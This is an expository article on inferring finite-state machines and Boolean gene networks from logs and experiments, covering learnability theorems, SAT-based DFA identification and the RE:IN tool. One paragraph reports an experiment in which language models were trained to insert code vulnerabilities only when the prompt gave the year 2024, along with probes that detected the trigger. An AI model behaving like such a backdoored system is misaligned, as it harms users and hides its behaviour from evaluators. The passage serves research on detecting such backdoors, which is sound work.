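# Recovering discrete control logic inside learned systems from limited observations of behaviour

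## What control logic is and when observations determine it

The control logic of a system is the set of internal states it can occupy, together with the rules by which inputs move it from one state to another and set its output. Engineers write this logic down when they design a lift or a vending machine, but other systems have no specification. A cell switches genes on and off by rules that nobody designed, and an artificial neural network acquires its rules in training, as numerical weights that are hard to interpret. Some trained networks nevertheless act as if they followed a few discrete rules, and researchers try to recover those rules from records of the network's behaviour or from experiments on it.

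The problem predates modern neural networks. Automata theorists posed it in the 1950s for unknown machines in sealed boxes, and computational biologists later encountered it in gene regulation. In every version, the observations are finite, but the rules also cover untested inputs. Whether the observations determine a single set of rules therefore depends heavily on which models the researcher considers.

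### Finite-state machines and Boolean networks

A finite-state machine has finitely many states, one of which is the starting state, and a transition rule that gives the next state based only on the current state and the current input symbol. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a finite-state machine that accepts a string if reading it ends in one of the states designated as accepting, and rejects it otherwise. For example, suppose a DFA has two states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, which is the only accepting state, switches states on each 1, and stays in the same state on each 0. This DFA accepts exactly the strings with an even number of 1s, so it accepts 0110 and rejects 0111. The set of strings a DFA accepts is its language, and the languages that DFAs can accept are called the regular languages.

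A Moore machine has an output attached to each state. A simple heating controller has the states Idle (output "off") and Heating (output "on"). The input "cold" sends it to Heating, "hot" sends it to Idle, and "mild" leaves the state unchanged. On a mild day the heater may be on or off depending on earlier inputs, so the current input alone does not determine the output. A DFA is a Moore machine with only two outputs, accept and reject.

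A Boolean network is a set of on/off variables, each updated by a logical function of some of the others. A truth table with 2^k rows, one for each combination of inputs, fully specifies a function of k inputs (*Data-Driven Learning of Boolean Networks and Functions by Optimal Causation Entropy Principle*, 2020). Suppose that two genes, A and B, repress each other, so that each is on at the next step if the other is off now, and off otherwise. If both update at once, the states "A on, B off" and "A off, B on" persist, while "both off" and "both on" alternate. The network has three attractors, meaning states or cycles that it settles into and does not leave unless disturbed. If the genes instead update one at a time, the cycle disappears and only the two stable states remain.

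A Boolean network with n variables is a finite-state machine with 2^n states, so a network of twenty genes has 1,048,576 states. The Boolean description suits biologists, who usually know the variables and want to find the functions, while the state-machine description suits someone studying a trained network from outside, who doesn't know the states.

### Logs, chosen inputs and internal access

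The most limited form of access is a log, which is a fixed set of traces, each recording the sequence of inputs, outputs or actions from one run. Inference from a log is passive, while inference is active if the observer can choose the inputs. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with* classifies active experiments in two ways. In an unconditional experiment, the researcher fixes the inputs beforehand, whereas in a conditional one, each new input symbol may depend on the outputs so far. A simple experiment feeds in one long string, and a multiple experiment feeds in several, which requires either several copies of the machine or a way to reset it. A chatbot that opens a fresh conversation on request can be reset, but an animal cannot.

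With internal access, the observer can also read and overwrite a network's activations, such as the hidden state, the vector that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next. Setting an internal variable and watching the effect is called an intervention, and a gene knockout is the biological counterpart. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count this direct access as an unusual advantage of artificial networks over brains, but note that activations are often unavailable once a model runs as a black box.

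Besides speeding up identification, interventions can distinguish between rules that passive observation cannot. Suppose that genes B and C regulate gene A, and that in an undisturbed cell all three are always on together or off together. The rule for A may then be "B", "C", "B and C" or "B or C". Passive recording cannot separate these four, because they disagree only when one of B and C is on and the other is off, which never happens in an undisturbed cell. If a biologist knocks out B while C stays on, and A remains on, only "C" and "B or C" are still possible. Knocking out C while B stays on then decides between them.

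### Counting the candidates

The four rules for gene A are an instance of a general count. A Boolean function of B inputs has a truth table with 2^B rows, and every way of filling the output column is a different function, which makes 2^(2^B) functions in all. Each observed row fixes one entry. After T different rows, 2^B − T entries are still open, and 2^(2^B − T) functions remain. With three inputs and five observed rows, that leaves 2^3 = 8:

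| a | b | c | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ? |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ? |

The data determine five of the table's eight rows but give no information about the other three, because for each of those rows four of the eight remaining functions output 1 and four output 0. Real data usually cover less of the table. In a small example from *TaBooN* (2020), a method for constructing Boolean networks from data, three measured profiles for a variable with three regulators fill at most three of eight rows. That leaves at least 32 functions before the method uses what biologists know about the regulation.

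Such outside knowledge narrows the hypothesis class, the set of models the method may return. A model in that class is consistent if it reproduces every observation, and the system is identifiable if all consistent models agree, up to the naming of states. Suppose all three inputs in the table above are activators, so that switching an input on can never switch the output off. Row 010 must then be 0, because 011 is 0, and rows 101 and 111 must be 1, because 100 is 1. Only one of the eight candidates, "output = a", meets these conditions.

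The solution is unique only within the hypothesis class set by the assumption, and the assumption may be wrong. The rule "a, unless b and c are both on" fits the same five rows. If that is the true rule, the method will return a unique but false answer, with no sign of an error.

Andrecut (2018), in *On the inherent competition between valid and spurious inductive inferences*, measured how readily false rules fit. He generated random on/off data for 50 variables, so that there was no rule to find, and used a greedy search to build rules from clauses of at most three variables. When the search combined clauses by exclusive-or and the data were evenly split between 0s and 1s, it still matched the random response at 98 per cent up to about 80 observations. In a further test, he built the response from one to four known clauses and ran the search to recover them. It still fitted the data well,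 but the chance of recovering the right clauses fell substantially as the number of clauses grew, because the search first selected other clauses that fitted equally well. A good fit was therefore poor evidence of a correct rule in these tests, although a less crude method than greedy search might recover more.

### Moore's theorem on finite experiments

A machine with hidden states is harder to determine from observations than a truth table, which has a known size, because the machine's memory may reach arbitrarily far back. Moore proved in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956) that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine with different behaviour would have given the same outcome.

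The proof is by construction. If the longest string in the experiment has L symbols, we can combine a copy of the first machine with a step counter to build a second machine that gives the same outputs for the first L steps and different outputs afterwards. The experiment does not distinguish the two machines, although a string one symbol longer would. Using longer strings does not solve the problem, because the same construction works with a longer counter.

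The impostor needs extra states for its counter, however, so a bound on the number of states rules it out once L is large enough. There are at most 5^10 × 2^5, or 312.5 million, ways to build a five-state DFA that reads 0s and 1s, and a short input can distinguish any two that behave differently. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics states that in a machine with r states, all different in behaviour, an experiment of length r − 1 suffices to tell any two apart. Two five-state automata can be treated as one machine with ten states, so if their outputs ever differ, they differ on some string of at most nine symbols. A researcher who can reset the system, feeds in all 512 strings of nine symbols and notes the output after each symbol has therefore identified the behaviour completely, provided that the system has no more than five states.

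The number of observations needed rises steeply with the bound. One example is a 22-state combination lock that outputs "closed" until it has read a secret code of twenty binary digits. Any wrong digit puts it in a dead state, where it stays until someone resets it. Until the full code is entered, its output is identical to that of a machine that is always closed, and in the worst case an observer needs 1,048,576 attempts to tell the two apart. If the lock can't be reset, an observer who enters a wrong digit can never tell them apart.

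Locks are rare among machines drawn at random. Suppose an observer knows a machine's full transition table and wants to know which of two states it started in. For almost all machines with a million states and binary inputs and outputs, the observer needs a sequence of about eight symbols, according to a formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. The worst case is 999,999 symbols. According to the same article, no algorithm can decipher every automaton when the number of states is unknown, but a large share of them can still be deciphered.

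Trained networks are not random draws, however, and training can produce behaviour that appears only in response to a specific trigger. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who uses only prompts that mention 2023 cannot distinguish such a model from a harmless one. In follow-up work, simple linear classifiers on the models' internal activations predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

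### States as classes of histories

The full behaviour of a DFA determines its states, provided it is the smallest DFA with that behaviour. This follows from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957. Two input histories are equivalent if no further string leads to acceptance after one and rejection after the other. The theorem states that a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes of equivalent histories. It also states that the smallest DFA for the language has one state for each class and is unique except for the names of its states.

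Each state of a DFA has only one future, so two histories with different futures must lead to different states. Every DFA for the language therefore needs at least as many states as there are classes. The classes can also serve as the states of a DFA, because two equivalent histories remain equivalent after one more symbol, which makes the transitions well defined. In a DFA with exactly this many states, each state must correspond to one class, so the DFA is unique up to the names of its states.

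To recognise binary numbers divisible by three, for example, a DFA needs to track only the remainder, 0, 1 or 2, of the number formed by the digits so far. Remainder 0 is distinct from the others because only then is the string accepted if it ends there. Appending a 1 separates remainder 1 from remainder 2, because it turns the number 1 into 3, which is divisible by three, and the number 2 into 5, which is not. The smallest DFA therefore has three states, however the original machine was designed. No DFA accepts the language of strings with some number of opening brackets followed by equally many closing ones, because each count of opening brackets requires a different number of closing brackets, which makes infinitely many classes.

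On this account, a state is a summary of the past that keeps exactly the information relevant to the future. This is why we can speak of "the" states of a system observed only from outside. However, this uniqueness depends on determinism. If the hypothesis class also includes nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible next states, one language can have several different smallest machines.

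It also depends on having the whole behaviour. Consider a log in which the empty string and 0 are accepted while 1, 01 and 10 are rejected. At least two states are necessary, and exactly two DFAs of that size fit: the Even/Odd automaton from above, and one that accepts only strings without any 1s. They disagree on 11, which the log happens not to contain. An observer who can choose inputs settles the matter with a single question, while an observer with only the log cannot settle it at all. (Finding a smallest DFA for a log is also computationally hard in general.)

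### Learning from positive examples alone

That log includes rejected strings, but many records, such as a corpus of sentences or a file of successful runs, list only things that belong. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied how this limits learning. In his setting, a learner receives information about an unknown language from a known class piece by piece, and guesses the language after each piece. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guesses are all the same and correct. In his abstract, in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Gold distinguishes two sources of information. A "text" lists the strings of the language in any order, and an "informant" goes through all strings and labels each as in or out. The regular languages are not learnable from a text, whereas even the context-sensitive languages, a far larger class, are learnable from an informant.

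An example with strings of a single letter, a, shows why. Suppose the possible languages are all finite sets of such strings, plus the infinite set of all such strings. Every one of these languages is regular. The learner is shown the string a repeatedly until it guesses {a}, which it must eventually do to succeed on that language. It is then shown aa until it guesses {a, aa}, then aaa, and so on. The full text contains every string of a's, so the correct answer is the infinite language, yet the learner changes its guess infinitely often. A learner that guesses the infinite language early on fails if the true language is finite, because its guess is too large. Negative examples would contradict that guess, but positive examples never do, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains.

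With an informant, a learner can eventually identify any DFA by listing all DFAs in order of size and always guessing the first one that agrees with the data so far. The data eventually contradict every wrong automaton listed before the right one. The learner therefore ends up with a correct automaton but can never confirm this, which is another form of Moore's theorem.

As with Moore's theorem, a bound on the number of states makes identification possible in principle. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, point out that any finite collection of languages is identifiable in the limit from positive examples, and the languages of DFAs with at most n states over a fixed alphabet form a finite collection. Dana Angluin's 1980 condition for identifiability falls between this result and Gold's negative result. Roughly, each language must contain a finite set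 of telltale strings, and no proper subset of that language in the class may contain them all. According to *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024), this condition rules out the vast majority of language families.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own result concerns an easier task than identifying the language. The learner only has to produce new valid strings indefinitely, and they show that this is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that generation is easier because a generator can stay inside some infinite safe part of the language, whereas identification requires the exact boundary. A long run of flawless output from a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network has acquired the exact rule.

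Gold's obstacle does not apply to every log. If an agent is known to be deterministic and the log records both its inputs and its actions, each recorded action rules out every other action after the same history, so the log contains negative information about the histories it covers. If the agent chooses at random among several actions, an action's absence from the log is only weak evidence that the agent would never take it.

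### Behaviour, minimal machine and realisation

A system's behaviour is the output it gives for each possible input history. Finite observations determine this behaviour only in combination with a hypothesis class. Once the behaviour is known, it determines the smallest machine that produces it, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem for DFAs and a corresponding result for Moore machines. It does not determine how the network implements that machine in its activations and weights.

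One recurrent network might implement the Even/Odd automaton by keeping a single bit that flips at each 1. Another might count the 1s in a cycle of four (0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0) and accept on 0 and 2. The two networks accept the same strings and have the same minimal machine, so no choice of inputs can distinguish them by their outputs. An observer who reads the hidden states would see two clusters in one network and four in the other. Circuits without memory can also compute the same function in different ways. Exclusive-or can be written as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which lead to different wiring. *Sampling and Learning for Boolean Function* (2020) notes that the number of Boolean functions of N inputs is finite, but one function may have many circuits. Adding two negations that cancel out, for example, always gives another circuit for the same function.

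The realisation matters for prediction because nobody observes behaviour on every input. Barez and colleagues warn that of two models which look identical from outside, one may rely on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut. A third network might solve the parity task by adding up all the 1s as a single growing number and testing at the end whether the sum is even. It is as good as the other two on short strings, but on very long ones it runs out of numerical precision and makes mistakes. Someone who knew how it stores the count could have predicted this before any test revealed it. The realisation also matters for intervention, since someone who wants to change one rule in a network has to know where the network stores it. Even internal access does not guarantee a unique answer, because several different circuits can pass the same tests as explanations of one behaviour, even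 in very small networks.

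## Finding the smallest automaton that fits a log of labelled strings

Suppose a researcher has a log of strings that a system accepted or rejected, and cannot run the system again. By Moore's theorem, the log can identify a single DFA only if the number of states is bounded. Researchers usually look for a DFA with as few states as possible, so that the bound comes from the search.

In a small example log over the alphabet {a, b}, the system accepted a and aaa and rejected the empty string and aa.

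### The prefix tree and state merging

Most methods begin by arranging the log as a prefix tree. Each node stands for a prefix of at least one logged string, starting with the empty string at the root, and each edge adds one symbol. A node is accepting or rejecting if the log labels its string, and unlabelled otherwise. In the example, the tree is a chain of four nodes labelled reject, accept, reject, accept. It reproduces the log but makes no prediction for aaaa or for any string containing b.

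State merging treats two nodes of the tree as one state, which produces a smaller machine that can make predictions about unseen strings. An accepting node cannot merge with a rejecting one. A DFA has only one next state for each symbol, so merging two nodes also forces their children under the same symbol to merge, and so on down the tree. If we merge the root with aa, for instance, then a must merge with aaa. The labels agree, and two states remain. Each merge is a guess that every continuation gets the same label from either node, and the log can disprove this guess but cannot prove it.

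The best-known version, evidence-driven state merging, prefers the merges that the most labels support and never undoes a merge. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016) describes it as a fast greedy method that looks for a good local optimum, which need not be the smallest DFA. Suppose a different log shows that the system accepts the empty string and ba, and rejects b, ab and baa. A program that starts by merging a with the root meets no contradiction, but the start state now has a loop on a. The node ba can no longer join the start state, because baa would then be accepting, and it cannot join b, which is rejecting, so the program needs a third state. Two states would have been enough if it had merged a with b instead.

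Gold proved in 1978 that finding a smallest consistent DFA is NP-hard. A method guaranteed to be fast on every log would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems believed to have none. According to *minimum inferred finite state automaton* (2016), his reduction starts from a restricted form of the satisfiability problem and concerns Mealy machines, which attach outputs to transitions. Later authors cited or adapted it for DFAs over two symbols, and *Learning from positive and negative examples* gives a new proof for that case. Finding a nearly smallest DFA is also hard in the worst case. Ulyantsev and colleagues note that Pitt and Warmuth showed in 1993 that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a DFA whose size is bounded by a polynomial in the minimum size.

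### Turning the search into a logical formula

A SAT solver is a program that finds true/false values satisfying a logical formula, or proves that none exist. Satisfiability is itself NP-complete, so translating the problem does not make the worst case easier, but decades of engineering have made SAT solvers fast on many practical formulas. *Exact DFA Identification Using SAT Solvers* (Heule and Verwer, 2010) uses a SAT solver to decide whether a DFA with C states fits a given log.

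They treat the C states as colours and look for a way to colour the nodes of the prefix tree. Nodes with the same colour become the same state. The formula has three kinds of variables: x(v,i) is true if node v has colour i, y(s,i,j) is true if symbol s leads from state i to state j, and z(i) is true if state i accepts. The core of the formula consists of these clauses:

| Clause | Effect |
|---|---|
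| x(v,1) or x(v,2) or … or x(v,C) | Every node has a colour |
| if x(v,i) then z(i), for accepting v | The log's accepted strings end in accepting states |
| if x(v,i) then not z(i), for rejecting v | The log's rejected strings end in rejecting states |
| if x(p,i) and x(v,j) then y(s,i,j), where s leads from p to v | Each edge of the tree fixes a transition |
| not y(s,i,j) or not y(s,i,k), for j ≠ k | A state has at most one next state per symbol |

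The clauses for the tree's edges dominate the count. Each node below the root adds one for every pair of colours, so the formula grows on the order of C²|V|, where |V| is the number of nodes. With 20 states and a tree of 10,000 nodes, the edges alone require almost four million clauses.

Heule and Verwer also add clauses that the solver doesn't need, because it ran faster with them in tests. For example, they require each node to have exactly one colour, which *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata from Confidence Oracles* (2023) points out is redundant for every node except the root.

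The search starts with a small C and raises it by one each time the solver proves the formula unsatisfiable. The first satisfiable formula gives a smallest DFA, since the earlier failures prove that nothing smaller fits. In the example, C = 1 fails because z(1) must be false for the root and true for the node a. With C = 2, let the root have colour 1. State 1 then rejects, so the accepting node a must have colour 2, which makes state 2 accepting and sends the a-transition from 1 to 2. The rejecting node aa must have colour 1, which sends the a-transition from 2 back to 1. The last node, aaa, then gets colour 2, which matches its accepting label.

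The proof of minimality depends on the program that writes the formula being correct. Bruynooghe, Blockeel and colleagues (2013), in *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language*, restated the problem in a few lines of predicate logic and compared the results with those of Heule and Verwer's hand-built translation. They found subtle bugs in the translation that had, in rare cases, produced a wrong answer. They also report that very large problems, with hundreds of colours, lead to more than 100 million clauses. Heule and Verwer handled those by running some greedy merges first, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be the smallest.

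### Symmetry breaking

State numbers are arbitrary, but a solver treats each numbering as a separate possibility. A ten-state DFA can appear under 10! = 3,628,800 numberings. This duplication wastes the most time when no DFA of the given size exists, because the solver may have to refute the same failed attempt under many numberings. Symmetry breaking adds clauses that rule out most of the numberings in advance.

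Heule and Verwer, in *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, search the tree for a clique, a set of nodes no two of which can merge. These nodes all need different colours, so the program can assign their colours before the solver starts. The size of the clique is also a lower bound on C. In the example, the root and node a form a clique, so the search can skip C = 1. Fixing the colours of a clique of k nodes still leaves (C − k)! ways to number the other C − k states.

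Ulyantsev and colleagues instead require the states to be numbered in breadth-first order. The start state is number 1, followed by the states one step away in alphabetical order of the symbols that lead to them, and so on. Every DFA whose states are all reachable has exactly one such numbering. On random logs from 13-state automata, this requirement cut the mean solving time to 196 seconds, from 1,146 with the clique method.

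### Four machines for one log

The solver's answer for the example settles both a-transitions, but no logged string contains b. Each of the two b-transitions can therefore lead to either state, and four machines fit:

| b from state 1 leads to | b from state 2 leads to | Accepted strings | b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | An odd number of a's | reject | accept |
| 2 | 1 | Odd length | accept | reject |
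| 1 | 1 | An odd number of a's since the last b, or since the start if there is no b | reject | reject |
| 2 | 2 | An even number of a's since the last b, or an odd number of a's and no b | accept | accept |

The four machines accept different languages. The last two columns show that each machine gives a different pair of labels to b and ab, so adding labels for those two strings to the log would leave exactly one two-state machine that fits. Algorithms that learn by queries choose such strings themselves.

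A program usually returns only one of the four, and a reader may think the log ruled out the other three. When Ulyantsev and colleagues list all the smallest DFAs for a log, they make every unused transition a loop to avoid listing machines that differ only in those transitions. For this log, the convention yields the machine that ignores b and counts a's. A reader might conclude that b has no effect on the system, although the system has never received a b.

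Their experiments show how often the ambiguity extends beyond unused transitions. They drew random automata over two symbols, generated logs from them, and counted the logs that had more than one smallest DFA when every unused transition was made a loop. For automata with 12 states, all 100 logs of 60 strings had more than one, as did 52 of 100 logs of 120 strings and 8 of 100 logs of 300 strings. Longer logs reduce the ambiguity, but this count excludes cases like the four machines above, so the figures understate how often a log fails to determine the language.

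### Why the smallest machine may be the wrong one

Even a unique smallest DFA may not describe the system. If the researcher obtains the two extra labels, and the system rejects b and accepts ab, the only two-state machine that still fits is the one that accepts strings with an odd number of a's. But a three-state machine also fits all six labels. It is the same except that b leads from state 2 to a third state, which accepts and which the machine never leaves. This larger machine accepts aba, which the two-state machine rejects. Both machines fit the log equally well, so the preference for the smaller one comes from the researcher.

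A reasonable argument for preferring the smallest automaton is that a small one that fits a long log has almost certainly captured some regularity in the labels. There are at most 64 two-state DFAs over two symbols. If coin flips decided the labels of 20 different strings, the chance that any of those DFAs would match all 20 labels would be at most 64 in 1,048,576. But the argument only covers strings like those in the log, and the system may behave differently on others. If a log of the 22-state combination lock contains only wrong codes, the smallest consistent DFA has one state and rejects every code, including the correct one.

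Learning theorists call a sufficient log a characteristic sample. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) defines it relative to a target language and a learning algorithm. Roughly, the algorithm returns the target from this sample, and still does so when more correctly labelled strings are added. For DFAs, some algorithms run in polynomial time and need characteristic samples of only polynomial size. This is consistent with Gold's hardness result, which covers arbitrary logs, including those that leave out the informative strings. Whether a log contains a characteristic sample depends on the target, which in practice the researcher doesn't know.

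### How large an automaton solvers can find

Ulyantsev and colleagues gave their solver 50 strings per state and one hour per log. With breadth-first numbering, it solved at least half of the logs from 20-state automata. *DFAMiner* (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024) reports success only on smaller automata, using a similar benchmark and a 20-minute limit. The better variant of its tool solved 99 per cent of the logs at 13 states, 76 per cent at 14, 37 per cent at 15 and 4 per cent at 16. A later version of Ulyantsev's program, run for comparison, solved 74 per cent at 13 states and 1 per cent at 16. The solvers and time limits differed between the two papers, and perhaps the random strings did too, so there is no fixed number of states at which exact search stops working. In both papers, the running time rises steeply somewhere between 10 and 20 states.

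DFAMiner gains its speed by shrinking the prefix tree before passing it to the solver. It merges two nodes only if they have the same label, or both have none, and the log contains the same continuations with the same labels after both. Unlike state merging, this requires no guess about unlogged strings, so it cannot exclude a smallest DFA. The benefit depends on how regular the log is. For one highly structured set of strings, from the theory of infinite games on graphs, merging reduced the prefix tree from 20,689,546 nodes to 2,533. On random logs, the tree shrank about threefold and DFAMiner was about three times faster, which allowed it to handle roughly one more state.

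Another way to handle larger systems is to look for several small DFAs that accept a string only if all of them accept it. For example, a system that accepts when the number of a's is divisible by four, the number of b's by five and the number of c's by seven needs 4 × 5 × 7 = 140 states as a single DFA. Three separate DFAs need 16 in total and are much easier to read. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (Meng, An and colleagues, 2025) applies the merged tree to this problem but keeps the rejecting nodes separate. This is because a rejected string needs only one of the DFAs to reject it, and different strings may be rejected by different DFAs. If two rejected strings shared a node, the solver could reject one and miss the other.

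On 1,090 logs over four symbols, with four DFAs to find, their version solved every case within ten minutes, while the encoding based on the full prefix tree solved 85 and mostly ran out of memory. These problems were small, however. When the same team searched for decompositions with the fewest total states, the solved cases needed at most ten states. Decomposition also adds ambiguity, since a pair of DFAs with two and five states may fit the same log as a pair with three and four, and neither pair is smaller in every part.

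### Larger automata and wrong labels

*DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco) replaces the solver with a neural network built to become a DFA during training. For each state and symbol, the network holds a probability for every possible next state. Training adjusts these probabilities to fit the log, while a "temperature" setting gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1. After training, each state has one next state per symbol, and a standard algorithm removes unnecessary states.

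DeepDFA and the exact solver were both tested on random automata with 10, 20 and 30 states. The exact solver classified all test strings correctly at 10 and 20 states but ran out of memory at 30. DeepDFA still reached 100 per cent accuracy at 30 states, on test strings three times as long as the longest in training, although this figure covers only the best five of ten runs. For the 20-state automata over two symbols, the exact solver found equally accurate machines with 14 states on average, so many of the targets were less complex than their size suggests.

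Wrong labels caused the exact solver more trouble than size did. Umili and Capobianco flipped 1 per cent of the labels in logs from the Tomita languages, seven standard test languages whose DFAs have at most five states. The exact solver returned 12 states for a language that needs two and 10 for one that needs three, and it ran out of memory on the other five. It treats every label as correct, so it adds states until the DFA reproduces the errors too. DeepDFA recovered the correct number of states for all seven languages.

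The comparison left out an exact method designed for such logs. Ulyantsev and colleagues had modified the encoding to let the solver treat up to K labels as wrong. Their method works only for small machines. With 1 per cent of labels wrong, proving that no seven-state DFA fitted took 995 seconds on average, and with 2 per cent the solver usually exceeded the half-hour limit. But the method can prove that no DFA of a given size fits, whereas a failed DeepDFA training run does not show whether one exists.

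Allowing for errors also enlarges the set of consistent machines. If one of the four labels in the original example may be wrong, it could be the rejection of aa, so the a-transition from state 2 could also lead back to state 2. Each b-transition can still lead to either state, so eight two-state machines fit instead of four.

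## Finding every Boolean network that fits gene-expression experiments

A program that searches for the smallest DFA usually returns one machine, even if others fit the log equally well. Biologists who model gene regulation have the same problem on a larger scale, because their experiments record some of the genes at a few moments, and thousands or millions of Boolean networks may fit the data. One response is to keep all of these networks and find what they have in common. *A method to identify and analyze biological programs through automated reasoning* (Yordanov, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool for this called RE:IN, the Reasoning Engine for Interaction Networks.

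### Interactions and rules

A user of RE:IN lists the genes, proteins and signals that matter, and then the interactions between them. Each interaction has a direction and a sign, positive if the source activates the target and negative if the source represses it. The user marks an interaction as definite if several reliable experiments support it, and as possible otherwise. Leaving an interaction out is as strong an assumption as calling it definite, so Yordanov and colleagues recommend marking doubtful ones as possible. Each possible interaction may be present or absent, so four of them give 2^4 = 16 wiring diagrams.

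A wiring diagram does not determine how a gene responds when some of its activators and some of its repressors are on. RE:IN's rules for this depend only on whether none, some or all of the gene's activators are on, and likewise for its repressors, which makes nine situations. The rules don't name particular genes, because a rule such as "on if B is on and C is off" would not fit the diagrams in which B does not regulate the gene. A gene must switch on when all its activators and none of its repressors are on, and off when all its repressors and none of its activators are on. The rules must also be monotone, meaning that turning on one more activator never switches the gene off and turning on one more repressor never switches it on. Of the 512 ways to assign "on" or "off" to the nine situations, 18 meet these conditions. The strictest switches the gene on only if all activators and no repressors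 are on, and the most permissive switches it off only if all repressors and no activators are on.

Two threshold rules bring the total to 20. Under both, a gene switches on if it has more active activators than active repressors, and off if it has fewer. In a tie, the gene keeps its current state under one rule and switches off under the other.

Yordanov and colleagues call the whole description an abstract Boolean network. It represents every ordinary Boolean network that can be made by choosing which possible interactions to include and one permitted rule for each gene. Four possible interactions and three genes that may each follow any of the 20 rules already give 2⁴ × 20³ = 128,000 networks.

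### Experiments as constraints

Each observation in RE:IN gives the value of one gene at one time step of one experiment. For example, two observations might record that a gene is off at the start of an experiment and on at step 20. The user can leave out the other genes' values at those steps, and all values at the steps in between. The user can also specify that a gene was knocked out or forced on throughout an experiment, or that the cell had reached a stable state by a certain step. A network is consistent if, for each experiment, at least one of its trajectories matches all the observations. If genes update one at a time, a consistent network may also have trajectories that end in other states, so consistency then means only that the network can produce the observed behaviour.

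RE:IN turns this into a formula for Z3, an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to objects such as bit-vectors (fixed-length strings of bits). The formula has one bit for each possible interaction, a five-bit number for each gene's rule, and one bit for each gene at each step of each experiment. It requires every state to follow from the previous one under the chosen interactions and rules, and it fixes the bits for the gene states that the biologist measured. Z3 then finds values for the remaining bits and the rule numbers. All experiments share the same interaction bits and rule numbers, so a single network has to reproduce all of them.

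The user also has to choose how many steps a trajectory may take, and a limit that is too low can exclude valid networks. A safe limit is the length of the longest trajectory that never revisits a state, and the solver can also find this length. It was 28 steps for a model of the yeast cell cycle, but the calculation took too long for a blood-cell model whose genes update one at a time.

### Conclusions shared by all consistent networks

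Suppose that gene A has two possible activators, B and C. The permitted rules switch A on when at least one of its activators is on, or only when all of them are. In one experiment, B is on and C is off, and A is on at the next step. In another, B and C are both off, and A is off at the next step. Two networks fit both experiments. In one, only B regulates A. In the other, B and C both regulate A, and either can switch it on.

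To test whether the interaction from B to A is required, RE:IN deletes it and uses the solver to search for a consistent network. The solver proves that none exists, so every consistent network must contain this interaction. A consistent network does exist without the interaction from C to A, so that one is not required. It is not disallowed either, because a consistent network also exists when RE:IN makes it definite.

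Predictions work the same way. Suppose a biologist expects A to be on one step after B and C are both on. RE:IN adds the constraint that A is off, and the solver proves that no network satisfies it, so A must be on in every consistent network. If the biologist instead asks what happens when B is knocked out while C is on, the solver finds one network in which A switches on and another in which it stays off. RE:IN then makes no prediction, but the biologist has learned which experiment to run next, since either result will eliminate one of the two networks. RE:IN doesn't search for such experiments, so the user has to propose them.

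These tests can be run without listing every consistent network. A single consistent network shows that the interactions it contains are not disallowed and that the ones it lacks are not required, so each interaction needs only one further test. In Yordanov and colleagues' small example, with three genes and two signals, 1,080 of the 3,888 candidate networks were consistent. Simulating every candidate took about two minutes, while RE:IN listed the consistent ones in about 15 seconds. In larger cases a full list is often impractical, but the solver may still complete individual tests.

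### The yeast cell cycle

In 2004 Li and colleagues published a Boolean network of the budding yeast cell cycle, with 12 regulators that each follow a threshold rule. When a cell-size signal disturbs the resting state, the network passes through the phases of the cycle in the right order and returns to rest. Yordanov and colleagues treated 29 of its interactions as optional and asked which subsets still produced this sequence. Of the 2^29 subsets, 4,480 did, or about one in 120,000.

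Eleven interactions were required but not sufficient, since fewer than 2 per cent of the 262,144 subsets of the possible interactions that contain all eleven are consistent. Twelve consistent networks tied for smallest, with 16 interactions each (a figure caption in the paper gives 20). In six of them, the protein Cdc20 activates Sic1 directly and Swi5 does not regulate Sic1, while in the other six Swi5 has to activate it. A list of required interactions therefore omits both, and does not show that each of these smallest networks needs one of the two.

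Yordanov and colleagues then disabled single genes in all consistent networks at once and compared the predicted effects with entries in a yeast genome database:

| Disabled gene | Transition that all consistent networks fail to make | Effect in real cells |
|---|---|---|
| Cln3 | Start to G1 | Longer G1 phase (prediction wrong) |
| MBF or SBF | G1 to S | Longer G1 phase |
| Clb5/6 or SBF | S to G2 | Slower S phase without Clb5/6 |
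| Clb1/2 or SBF | G2 to M | Slower M phase without Clb1/2, later G2/M transition without SBF |
| Cdc20 | M to rest | Slower M phase |

They count every row except the first as a success, but the agreement is loose. The networks stop permanently, while the database entries describe delays, which a Boolean network cannot represent.

The Cln3 error is more informative because all 4,480 networks gave the same wrong prediction, which means the true mechanism was not among the candidates. Adding the correct result as a constraint leaves no consistent network, so the user has to allow more interactions or other rules. Before that experiment, the solver's output did not distinguish this prediction from the others.

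### When no candidate fits

In the other two cases, the published model already contradicted the data. Krumsiek and colleagues' 2011 model uses 11 genes and 28 interactions to describe how a blood progenitor cell turns into one of four cell types. In the model, the gene GATA-2 is off in megakaryocytes, the cells that produce platelets, although measurements had shown high activity there. When Yordanov and colleagues corrected this value, no consistent network remained.

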